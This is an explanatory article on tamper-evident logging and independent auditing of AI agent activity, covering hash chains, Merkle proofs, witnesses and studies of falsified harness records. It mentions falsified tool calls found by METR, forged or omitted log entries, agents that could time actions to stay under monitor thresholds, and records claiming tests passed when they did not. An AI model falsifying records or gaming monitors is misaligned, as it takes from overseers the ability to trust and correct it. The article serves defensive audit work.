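A toy function small enough to compute by hand shows the effect. A number stands for the text of each entry, h(0) is 0, and each new fingerprint h(i) is the last three digits of 31 × h(i−1) + the entry's number. The office agent reads the confidential note (23), writes the summary (41) and emails the supplier (58).

| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 1 becomes "read a public note" (19) |
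|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the confidential note | 23 | 23 | 19 |
| 2. Wrote the summary | 41 | 31 × 23 + 41 = 754 | 31 × 19 + 41 = 630 |
| 3. Emailed the supplier | 58 | 31 × 754 + 58 = 23,432, so 432 | 31 × 630 + 58 = 19,588, so 588 |

If someone changes entry 1 but not the stored fingerprints, a verifier who recomputes the first fingerprint gets 19, but the log has 23. If the forger replaces the 23 with 19, the second fingerprint no longer matches, because the verifier now gets 630 and the log has 754. Correcting the second fingerprint causes a mismatch in the third.

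But once the forger also corrects the third fingerprint, every check passes, and only someone who had kept the number 432 elsewhere could tell the false chain from the true one. A hash chain by itself therefore detects a careless edit but not a complete rewrite by someone who holds the whole log.

Rewriting a hash chain is also fast. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that stores every agent action in a hash chain, at about 48 microseconds per entry. At that speed, rebuilding a chain of a million entries takes less than a minute.

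The toy function also has a weakness that SHA-256 does not. A forger could change the third entry's number to 902, and the chain would end in 432 again. Finding such an entry is infeasible with SHA-256, so a single stored fingerprint is enough to protect everything before it.

Two practical details can cause false alarms. First, the same entry must always produce the same bytes, or its fingerprint will change even though nobody has touched it. JSON, a common log format, allows the same data in several forms, for example with the fields in a different order, so Bindschaedler and colleagues use a binary format with fixed rules. Second, when an agent makes several calls at once, the recorder has to put the entries into one order. The Bindschaedler recorder does this through a single writer and marks such calls as a group, so that an investigator doesn't mistake the order of writing for cause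 and effect.

### Keys that the recorder erases

A recorder could sign each entry with a secret key, so that only someone with the key could rebuild the chain. But the key is on the recorder's machine, so an intruder who takes over that machine gets both the key and the log.

Bellare and Yee (1997), in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*, proposed replacing the key at intervals and erasing the old one. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, replace it after every entry. In a simplified version, the recorder and a trusted second machine begin with the same secret key K(1), and the recorder then repeats these steps:

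1. It computes h(i) and a tag from K(i) and h(i), which only someone with K(i) could produce.
2. It stores the entry with its tag.
3. It computes the next key, K(i+1) = H(K(i)).
4. It erases K(i).

Suppose an intruder takes over after entry 1,000 and finds K(1001). The intruder can then compute every later key and forge every later entry. But H can't feasibly be run backwards, so the intruder can't recover earlier keys such as K(500), which is needed to make a valid tag for a changed entry 500. The second machine still has K(1), so it can recompute all the keys and check every tag.

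The intruder can still delete entries from the end of the log. If the intruder deletes everything after entry 900, the remaining 900 tags are all still valid, so the second machine can detect the loss only if it has an expected entry count. The recorder should therefore send it the current count regularly.

Erasure can also fail without anyone noticing. Developers often run agents in virtual machines and save snapshots of them. A snapshot of the recorder's machine contains the key in use when it was taken, and anyone who obtains the snapshot can compute that key and every later one.

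### Checkpoints and timestamps held by someone else

Sending the latest fingerprint to another party is simpler, and it also catches a rewrite by the recorder's own operator. This checkpoint contains the fingerprint, the number of entries and the time, which in the toy example would be 432, 3 and the time of the email. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains that without an independent checkpoint, even a signed chain that passes every check could have been rewritten.

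A checkpoint protects only the entries before it. If the recorder sends one every 100 entries, an intruder can rewrite up to the last 99 without contradicting any checkpoint. More frequent checkpoints leave fewer entries exposed. An operator who wants more time to rewrite entries could delay a checkpoint and blame the network, so the other party should expect checkpoints on a schedule and ask about any that are missing.

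The other party can be a customer, an auditor or a timestamping service. A timestamping service signs the fingerprint together with the current time, which shows that the entries existed by then, so nobody can later insert an approval and backdate it to before that time. Suppose the office agent emails the supplier at 10:05 and the service timestamps the log at 10:10. A manager who approves the email at noon can't make the approval look earlier than the email, because the 10:10 fingerprint doesn't include it.

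Someone could prepare an entry a week before getting it timestamped, and the timestamp wouldn't show the delay. To rule that out, the recorder can write the service's latest signature into the log. Nobody could have predicted that signature, so every entry after it in the chain must be newer than it is.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their checkpoints on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain and no single company can edit. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. Two companies that already agree on a timestamping service or a shared log may find that cheaper. A blockchain helps when the two sides of a dispute had not agreed on a neutral party beforehand. This reasoning is plausible, but the researchers did not build or measure the alternatives.

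The blockchain stores only fingerprints, which can't be turned back into entries. If the company loses the log and has no copy, the checkpoint proves only that a log existed.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

A hash chain is inconvenient for checking a single entry. To connect entry 17 with a checkpoint a million entries later, an auditor has to recompute every fingerprint in between. A Merkle tree combines fingerprints in pairs, so the auditor has to recompute far fewer of them.

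If a log has four entries with fingerprints *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the recorder computes *ab* = H(*a*, *b*) and *cd* = H(*c*, *d*), then combines these into the root, H(*ab*, *cd*), which serves as the checkpoint. To prove that the second entry is in the log, the recorder supplies *a* and *cd*. The auditor computes *b* from the entry, combines it with *a* to get *ab*, combines that with *cd*, and compares the result with the root. If the entry had been changed, the result would not match the root.

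This inclusion proof needs two fingerprints for a log of four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries therefore needs 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The proof contains fingerprints but none of the other entries.

An auditor who holds an old root can also check that the log has only grown since then. Suppose two entries, with fingerprints *e* and *f*, are added after the first four. The new root is H(old root, *ef*), where *ef* = H(*e*, *f*). The recorder supplies *ef*, and the auditor hashes it with the old root. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged and still come first. This consistency proof needs a few more fingerprints when the old log doesn't fill a complete part of the tree, but for a million entries it never needs more than 21, or 672 bytes.

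*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) develops both kinds of proof for audit logs. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses these proofs at large scale.

The prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues builds a separate tree for each batch of entries, then chains the roots together. With 100 entries to a batch, a proof takes seven fingerprints within the batch and one more to link it to the chain. But the design has no short consistency proof, so a verifier has to follow the links through 10,000 batches to check that a log of a million entries is continuous.

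### Witnesses against two versions of a log

Even with these proofs, an operator can keep two logs, showing the customer one that contains the email to the supplier and the auditor one that omits it. Each log has its own root, and all its inclusion and consistency proofs are valid for that root. The customer and auditor can detect the deception only by comparing roots.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this case along with simpler tampering, at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The hash chain detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last entry, because no later fingerprint depended on that entry, but the tree detected them. The edits evidently didn't include recomputing the later fingerprints, since a rebuilt chain would have passed at every position.

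The researchers then re-recorded the log from each of the ten positions onward, leaving two internally valid versions each time. Checking the chain and the tree caught none of these forks, but comparing the log with the published checkpoints caught all ten. This result matters more, because anyone who controls the log and knows how it works would rebuild the fingerprints.

A reader who can't contact the other readers can rely on witnesses. A witness stores the last root it signed for a log and signs a new one only if it receives a consistency proof from the old root to the new one. Readers accept only roots that carry enough witness signatures.

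If a log has five witnesses and readers require four signatures, two conflicting roots would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness never signs conflicting roots, so the operator would have to corrupt at least three witnesses. The log also keeps working if one witness is offline.

Witnesses only help if they are independent, so five servers under the same administrator count as one witness. A witness receives only fingerprints of the entries, so the agent's work stays private, but the witness can't check whether the entries are true or whether any are missing.

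### What an entry must hold

These measures help only if the entries contain the facts that the rules depend on. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each entry, based on their work with recorded runs. The field names in the table come from their proposal, and the rules are illustrations.

| Field | A rule that needs it |
|---|---|
| timestamp | Export customer data only within 24 hours of consent |
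| session_id | An approval expires when the session ends |
| actor | Nobody may approve a payment they requested |
| tool, action | No sending after reading, whichever tool does the sending |
| object | Send only documents that the manager has approved |
| recipient | Pay at most 5,000 a day to any one payee |
| source, trust_domain | Accept a payee only from the bank's own data |
| approval_id | Use each approval once |
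| state_before, state_after | Delete the old files only after the backup is complete |

Whether an action breaks a rule can depend solely on when it happens. Kekatos and colleagues ran a monitor on logs they had written themselves, with a rule that data exports need consent from the last 24 hours. The monitor passed an export made 12 hours after consent but flagged the same export as a violation when it came 48 hours after consent. They could not test such a rule on the 1,545 banking runs from AgentDojo because none of the runs contained a timestamp.

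The researchers also point out that adding a field to the record doesn't ensure it will be filled. In AgentDojo, where users can never approve anything, an approval_id field would stay empty. A company that wants to enforce approvals therefore has to build a step where someone can give them.

Standards are beginning to cover this. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing standards for identity and permissions could apply to agents. It was a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. An IETF working group adopted it and by September 2026 had replaced it with its own draft, AIMS, which is still unfinished and creates no legal duty.

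According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the first version of AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records and lists seven minimum fields. The fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as a recipient. With only those fields, the record of the office run would show that the agent sent an email but not whether it went to Maria or to the supplier, so a monitor couldn't apply the office rule.

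The schema by Bindschaedler and colleagues stores the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran. If different components supply the two, a mismatch could expose falsified tool calls like those METR found. The schema also stores the verdict and the version of the policy behind it, fingerprints of the agent's code and tools, and, for a task that came from another agent, the matching entry in that agent's log.

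The record leaves out the model's reasoning because its format varies between models, it may be sensitive, and some providers may forbid customers to log it. This is a serious drawback, since an investigator loses the agent's own account of its motives.

An approval needs more than an identifier, and in Jing's system it applies to the exact bytes of the file that will run. An early version checked only the description of the action, so an agent could change the file after getting it approved. Across 31 cases of this attack and other misuse of approvals, the share blocked rose from 61% to 90% when the component that runs the file checked it again just before execution. Another version let agents use an approval twice. Storing each use fixed this, but the agent must also be unable to reset the record of uses.

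### Before the effect or after it

The recorder can write an entry before or after an action takes effect. If it writes the entry afterwards, and the machine crashes after sending an email but before recording it, the record will have no entry for that email. If it writes the entry beforehand, the record may contain an email that was never sent.

Writing two entries, one for what is about to happen and one for the result, avoids most of the problem. If the second entry is missing, the outcome is unknown, but the reviewer can usually find it in the mail provider's log. Jing goes further and keeps separate entries for the decision, the execution, the receipt and the closing of the case. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the proposal and the effect into a single record, which they can complete only after the action returns, so a crash before then could lose the record of both.

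The monitor's counters have to work the same way. Before a transfer of 900, the monitor should add 900 to the day's total and subtract it only if the bank confirms that the transfer failed. If the outcome is unknown, the amount should still count. This will sometimes block a permitted transfer, but it never lets the agent exceed the limit because of a crash.

### When the log fails

If the recorder can't write an entry, the agent can either stop or continue without one. Stopping only for risky actions can make a sequence rule fail. Reading a confidential note is harmless by itself, but the office rule depends on a record of it. If the log is down when the agent reads the note and working again when it emails the supplier, the monitor will allow the email.

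Without a working log, the agent should therefore take only actions that no rule depends on. In the office example, the agent could keep listing folder names but should not open files. A full disk should also count as a failure, since an agent can fill a disk with its own output, by accident or on purpose. If the system stops when the disk is full, the agent gains nothing by filling it.

A late checkpoint is less serious. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the agent keeps working when the blockchain is unavailable, and the recorder keeps writing local entries. The delay only lengthens the stretch of entries that an intruder could rewrite.

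Developers should deliberately test how the system behaves when something fails. Jing ran 32 cases with broken preconditions, such as a missing policy or a log that nobody could write to. The system refused to act in 87.5% of them and did not fail safely in the other four. At one point, a change to the code also stopped one of the simulated faults from taking effect, which lowered the score for a reason unrelated to the system's safety.

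A log can also lose entries while it appears to work. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 9.7% of the entries disappeared, and with eight programs the loss was 31.3%. Some lines were damaged, and the program that read the log skipped them without a warning. The lost entries could easily include the one that a rule needs. Letting only one program write at a time, and forcing each entry onto the disk before continuing, reduced the loss to zero but made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

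### Summaries that someone can recompute

The supervisor's memory also includes counters, flags and summaries, which the monitor derives from the entries. Protecting the entries is of little use if someone can change the counter, so the supervisor should treat every derived value as a temporary copy and recompute it from the entries from time to time. If the stored total is 3,600 and the entries add up to 4,500, the entries are the better evidence, and someone should find out why they differ.

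A summary by a language model is harder to check, because the same model may write a different one the next time. The supervisor can store each summary with the range of entries it covers and the model and prompt that produced it. It can also periodically have a model write a new summary from the original entries, so that an early mistake doesn't pass from one summary to the next. In the invented run of 400 cycles with 500 tokens each, doing this every 100 cycles means reading 50,000, 100,000, 150,000 and 200,000 tokens. With the 0.24 million tokens for the running summary, the total is 0.74 million, compared with 40 million for rereading everything at each cycle.

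### Reading is a separate permission

An agent may have good reasons to read the record. For example, after the harness shortens the message list, the agent could look up which files it has already opened. A read-only copy of its own actions lets it do this without letting it alter the record.

The agent should not see the monitor's suspicion scores or thresholds, because if it knew how close it was to an alarm, it could time its actions to stay below the threshold. Logs may also contain sensitive data about users, which Pirch and colleagues give as another reason to restrict reading. In one of their tests, an add-on could read another add-on's private log on three of the four agents; the test didn't apply to the fourth.

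The same separation makes sense for the other parties. The monitor needs to read entries and add its verdicts, but not to edit anything. A reviewer needs to read entries and add comments. The storage administrator doesn't need to read the entries, and encrypting each one with its own key can prevent that. The company can then also erase an entry later by destroying its key.

### What it costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured each layer of their prototype on 10,000 simulated actions, in 30 runs. Each row of the table adds one layer to the row above.

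| Recorder | Median time per entry | 99th percentile | Bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20 µs | 31 µs | 272 |
| Structured entries in a binary format | 6 µs | 10 µs | 476 |
| With a hash chain | 48 µs | 77 µs | 477 |
| With a Merkle tree for every 100 entries | 49 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| With a signed checkpoint for every 100 entries | 48 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

The hash chain accounts for most of the typical delay, and the complete system takes about 27 microseconds longer per entry than the plain log. Closing a batch is much slower, but it affects only one entry in a hundred, and a real system could sign its checkpoints in the background. Even 30 milliseconds is short compared with a model's response time. A million entries would take about half a gigabyte, or more if the recorder kept the full text of everything the agent read.

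The researchers also replayed 38 actions from real runs of a coding agent, and the complete system added about 14 microseconds to each. The sample is small and the prototype ran on a single computer, but the overhead is so low that a large error would hardly change the conclusion.

A more structured log also helps investigators. In a simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant. A search by field in the structured log returned only that one. The researchers chose the queries and the simple text search used as the baseline, so this shows an advantage over the most basic kind of log, not over a mature logging product.

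Each checkpoint on a blockchain costs money, so the total depends on how often the recorder sends one. At one action per second and 100 entries per checkpoint, an intruder could rewrite at most the last 100 seconds. Checkpointing 100,000 entries at this rate would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Reducing the window to ten seconds multiplies both prices by ten. The researchers measured the computation on a test network but assumed the fees, which change constantly.

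Reading the log can become slower than writing to it. Jing found that looking up an approval took longer as the log grew, because the program searched the whole file. At 50,000 entries, finding the newest approval took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. The log of a system that makes a few hundred decisions a day reaches that length within a month or two.

Searching backwards from the end of the record reduced the time to find the newest approval to under one millisecond. Finding the oldest still took 228 milliseconds, and an attacker could slow the system down by repeatedly citing old approvals. An index would avoid the search, and the supervisor could rebuild it from the entries if it were damaged. Having approvals expire after a day would also limit any search to the last day's entries.

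## What an auditor can and cannot conclude from the record

Suppose the record of the office agent's run passes every cryptographic check. The hash chain is intact, the root matches the checkpoint, and the witnesses have signed it. An auditor who wasn't there still has to work out what the agent did, and these checks establish only that the record has integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the recorder wrote them. The auditor also needs to know whether the record is complete, so that nothing is missing, and whether it is true, so that each entry describes what happened. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold:

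- If the recorder never wrote an entry for the confidential note, the other entries can be unchanged and true, but the record is incomplete.
- The falsified tool calls that METR found did have entries, and nobody altered those entries later, but they showed a command that had not run.
- If an administrator corrects a misspelt name in an old entry, the chain no longer verifies, although the record is complete and accurate.

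An entry can also be genuine but cover less than a reader assumes. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) describe a company that stored fingerprints of public web addresses. Its program stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes, and 74 addresses returned exactly that amount. A fingerprint of a page cut off at that point is correct, and anyone can sign or timestamp it, but it is evidence only about the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that every important record state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what it left out.

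### Fixing the claim before reading the record

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes settling four things before anyone opens a log: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A claim such as "our agent is safe" does not specify any of these.

In the paper's example, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this claim is that every external email the agent sent with an attachment in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out.

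This claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once. Fixing the wording in advance stops the firm from narrowing the claim further after a bad email turns up.

The verdict on a claim can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

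### Two histories with the same log

Suppose the auditor has only the log that the agent writes. Two histories of March are possible:

1. The agent sends emails *a* and *b*, each with a valid grant. The log lists *a* and *b*, and the claim is true.
2. The agent also sends email *c* without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The log again lists *a* and *b*, but the claim is false.

A rule that uses only this log has the same input in both histories, so it must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

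Signatures and hash chains don't help an auditor tell the two logs apart. They cover only entries that exist, so both logs have the same valid signatures, hash chain and checkpoints. Reading more carefully doesn't help either, because there is no difference to find.

Likewise, if only the agent records approvals, the log can be identical whether or not a manager approved the email.

Soundness allows no wrong verdicts. Even an auditor who accepts some risk of error needs a second source, because the agent's log doesn't show how often the agent leaves violations out.

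An auditor can refute the claim that every email had a grant much more easily than support it. One genuine email without a grant refutes it, however many other emails are missing from the record. Because the violation is a missing grant, the grant log must be complete for the whole period in which someone could have approved that email. Otherwise, the grant may have been given and its record lost. To support the claim, the auditor must check every email and have evidence that none went unrecorded.

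### Three emails in the log and four at the gateway

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* works through the example with invented records from three sources. The agent writes its own log, and the authorisation server records the grants. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, records each delivery and computes the attachment's hash.

| Email | Agent log | Grant log | Finding |
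|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | A user approved that grant four seconds before delivery, for the same recipient and attachment | Meets P-7 |
| tx-23 | Has a confirmation from the chat interface but no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Violates P-7 |
| tx-31 | Names no grant | A storage migration lost the entries for that hour | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | Has no entry | No matching grant | Undecidable |

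Email tx-23 alone contradicts the claim about March, because P-7 requires a grant from the server and the record shows only a confirmation that the chat interface logged under the user's account. The user may still have meant to send the email. The auditor should not call tx-31 a violation, because the missing grant may have been among the lost entries, but should report the loss as a failure of record-keeping.

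The auditor can't count the fourth email as a violation without knowing who sent it, because the claim covers only emails that the agent sent. The agent's log is signed and its chain verifies, but it lists only three external emails with attachments, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, or the log may have dropped the entry. The account is shared, so a person may also have sent it. The gateway could settle such cases in future by recording which program sent each email. It could also check for a grant before delivery, which would have stopped tx-23.

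In this case, the audited party is the agent and the team responsible for it, so the gateway and the server count as independent because other teams run them. That may satisfy the firm's own management. A customer who suspects the whole firm would have to treat all three logs as written by the audited party, and would need a record from outside the firm, such as the log from the recipient's mail server.

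### What agents record today

The proof shows what a dishonest log could hide, but not how often real logs are wrong. In *HEARSAY*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this with coding agents. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove it.

They first examined 16 agent frameworks with public source code, including Codex and Gemini CLI. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the program that wrote it. Thirteen keep no append-only log. The other three keep one, but the framework itself writes it, and in one case also computes a checksum for it.

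A language model made these judgements by reading the source code and had to quote a file and line for each one. A second model from another vendor gave the same verdict in 15 of the 16 cases and also found no such record in any framework. Human reviewers checked only the disputed verdict, and upheld the first model's answer. The finding covers only the frameworks as published, so a company that adds its own gateway may have better evidence.

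To test what a hash chain adds, the researchers gave one to aider, a coding agent, and then made aider's harness write false records. In 14 runs, the harness left out a reply from the model. In 14 others, it added a statement, which the model had never made, that the whole test suite had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs. This was predictable because a chain protects whatever the harness writes, but a buyer who hears that a log is "tamper-proof" could easily expect its contents to be true.

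SWE-agent's records were incomplete even without interference. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the record lacked calls the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing. Of these, 21 were in replies with several calls, 14 had an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and the researchers couldn't explain the other two.

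Because the harness refused nearly all of these calls, few if any of the actions missing from the record took effect. They still matter to an investigator because an attempt can reveal what an agent was trying to do. Gaps like these were uncommon elsewhere. Among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and almost all of those came from SWE-agent.

### How well readers notice a false record

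Dai and colleagues also tested whether a careful reader can make up for a weak record. They ran an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 in five harnesses, twice on each of 14 programming tasks, for a total of 140 runs of at most seven minutes each. Three language models then read the records and explained what had gone wrong in the code and whether the agent had fixed it.

Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 74%. When they had only the final code to read, none of them named it in more than 17% of runs.

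The models were worse at judging their own evidence. Each model had to quote the passages behind its answer and label each one as corroborated or as only the agent's own words. A program then determined who had written each passage. Claude labelled 87% of its quotations as corroborated, but the true share was 69%. For DeepSeek the figures were 94% and 48%, and for Gemini 96% and 41%. Even the lower figures overstate independent corroboration, because they include tool output that the harness itself had filed. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness. An auditor who uses a language model should therefore have a program look up the source of each quotation.

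To test whether false records could be detected, the researchers took 115 records and altered a copy of each by removing one item, rewording one, or adding one that never happened. They refined the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, one of the three readers, could not reliably pick the altered copy when shown both versions side by side. Twenty volunteers judged the same copies. Three volunteers judged each copy, and the majority decided.

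| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations only because it flagged so many records. Claude was the most useful reader, but it missed half of the alterations. If one record in a hundred were false, only about one in twelve of Claude's flags and about one in fifty of Gemini's would be correct. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, not professional auditors, so specialists might do better than the volunteers' 37%.

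Omissions were especially hard to spot, as the proof would suggest. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. The invented statement about the tests was easier to spot, because the record contained no output from any such test run. Claude caught it all 14 times when asked about faithfulness, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the statement as the agent's own report all 14 times.

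### A second writer at two boundaries

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a program outside the harness that keeps its own record of the run. They placed it at two points that a harness can't avoid. A proxy at the model boundary logs every request to the model and every reply, while a tracer at the environment boundary logs every process that starts and every file that changes. Both logs go into an append-only ledger that the harness can't write to.

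After the run, a program splits the harness's record into small units, such as one piece of the model's text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output. It then compares the units in both directions. If *L* is the set of units in the ledger, *R* the set in the record, and *X* the set of units that the harness may legitimately write by itself, then

omissions = *L* \ *R*, and additions = *R* \ (*L* ∪ *X*),

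where the backslash means "without". A reworded entry counts as an addition, because its new text never passed either boundary. If the model proposed three tool calls in one reply and SWE-agent's record has none of them, the first comparison reports the missing calls. The second one reports aider's invented statement, since the ledger has no reply with those words.

The set of exemptions, *X*, is needed because a harness adds some text of its own, such as an error message. If *X* is too small, accurate records cause false alarms, and if it is too large, false entries go undetected. The results therefore depend partly on when the researchers chose the exemptions.

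| Test | Alterations reported | Unaltered records flagged for additions |
|---|---|---|
| Aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Runs with Claude Sonnet 5, original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 with all exemptions |
| Runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
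| Runs with GPT-5.5 on the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The tests with GPT-5.5 are the best evidence because the researchers had committed to every rule before the records existed. The rules were strict enough to flag all 199 unaltered records when the researchers compared each one with the ledger of a different task. There were no false alarms in 84 records, but the true false-alarm rate could still be 3% or 4%.

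The earlier test with DeepSeek is a better guide to what happens when an auditor meets a new record format. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the audit flagged almost a third of the honest records. Most of these false alarms came from a final tool output that the harness stores but never sends back to the model. The researchers had exempted such outputs for one format and extended the exemption to two more only after reading the records. An auditor who starts on an unfamiliar harness should expect to make similar adjustments.

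The zero in the table for the three harnesses also covers only additions. The other comparison found real omissions in 15 of the same 84 records, all of them SWE-agent's. SWE-agent had dropped calls in 19 runs, so the comparison missed four of them under the thresholds the researchers had set in advance. It did better on the omissions they had planted, catching 29 out of 30.

### Ways the second account can fail

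The proxy sees every tool output except the last, because the earlier ones go back to the model. For the last output, the ledger holds only the exit code, a number that shows whether the process ended normally. In the three-harness test, the checks missed one reworded entry, which changed a failed test to a passed one in the final output, probably the line a reviewer would most like to rely on.

A harness can also give the model and the record the same false result. In 14 runs, the researchers set up the harness to change a failed test to a pass before the result reached either one. Eleven of those runs had a failed result to change. In those 11, the log of model traffic contained the same false line as the record, so comparing the two revealed nothing. Checking the exit codes caught the false result in all 11 and raised no alarm in 14 runs with unaltered results. The second writer therefore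 has to watch both boundaries.

The researchers then gave a language model the checking rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused genuine text from the same run succeeded, because the comparison checked only whether the text had occurred. A stricter version, which counts how often each item occurred, caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but also flagged 2 of 21 records with no false entries from one harness.

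An auditor's largest assumption is that the operator, the company that runs the agent and the ledger, is honest. The operator owns the database and could remove its protections. An auditor can check the ledger against the model provider's copies of the calls, which the operator can't change. For the 84 runs, the researchers retrieved copies of all 708 calls, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. But for the two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls, and if a company runs a model on its own machines, there are no outside copies to check.

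The tasks were also short. Nobody has shown that the comparison works as well on runs that last for days, in which a harness may shorten its message list many times or start other agents.

A match between the ledger and the record doesn't prove that the agent's statements are true or that nothing happened elsewhere. Ruling out activity elsewhere requires evidence that the record covers everything the agent did. In the 84 runs, that evidence is the harness's isolation, since its only network connection was through the proxy and no attempt to connect elsewhere succeeded.

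### How independent the auditor is

An auditor with good records can still judge them poorly. Auditing codes usually treat independence as a yes-or-no matter of money and relationships. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that this isn't enough when the auditor uses AI, and they grade independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. The second is what they call the substrate, which is the model family, tools, safeguards and hosting that two systems may share.

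| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent | Who could falsify the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model version, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, before anyone signs the record |
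| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor | No trained component | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor who uses the agent's model to read the agent's own account therefore gets 0. If a vendor won't disclose which model it uses, the middle grade can't exceed 1.

The reason for grading the substrate is that similar models tend to make similar mistakes. If *n* reviewers have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

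*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine model judges from seven families provided roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. METR's trouble with the summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself involved in the July incident, points the same way, but METR didn't test whether a model from another company would have done better.

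Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculate how many faults different audits would find. The figures come from a declared model whose inputs they chose, not from measurements. For an internal team that uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs, they assume that 90% of one reviewer's misses come from shared weaknesses. The second agent then catches only 9.9% of the faults that the first missed. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what it finds, so it reports 5.9% of the missed faults. Other plausible inputs give 2.0% to 15.7%.

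That figure applies to two of the model's four kinds of fault. The same audit finds none of the other two, rewritten logs and secret coordination between agents, because the model assumes that only tamper-evident records can reveal them. That assumption is reasonable for rewritten logs.

The comparison most relevant to a buyer is between an outside firm that uses the agent's model family and an internal team with a different model, fixed checking programs and better records. For the kind of fault that each handles worst, the calculation gives 8.9% for the outside firm and 51.6% for the internal team. The second figure depends heavily on how much the different technology is assumed to help, and falls to 30.6% under a more cautious assumption. The calculation also ignores false findings and anything the human auditors discover by themselves.

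Ghanem and Al-Bander say nobody should quote these numbers as detection rates for real systems. The grades are more useful as a list of questions to ask an auditor: who pays them, which model they use, and who could have changed what they read.

### Deciding how much to check

The core of the second writer is only about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format. In the three-harness test, the ledger needed 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept every version. Maintenance is probably a bigger burden than storage, since a harness update can change the format and cause new false alarms.

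Reviewers' time is also limited. In the three-harness test, 18% of the unaltered records had a reported omission. At that rate, a company with 1,000 runs a day would have about 180 records to look into each day, even if nobody had tampered with any. Most of SWE-agent's gaps had one of two causes, so a reviewer could group them. But when a harness routinely drops calls, a deliberate omission is harder to notice. Changing the harness to record refused calls would be better than teaching reviewers to ignore the gaps they leave.

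A company doesn't need this much checking for everything an agent does. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends naming a second writer for each kind of consequential action and regularly comparing the two accounts. For example, the company could compare the office agent's record with the mail provider's log every day and leave the agent's folder listings unchecked. This would save effort, but the company could no longer claim that the record of every action is complete.

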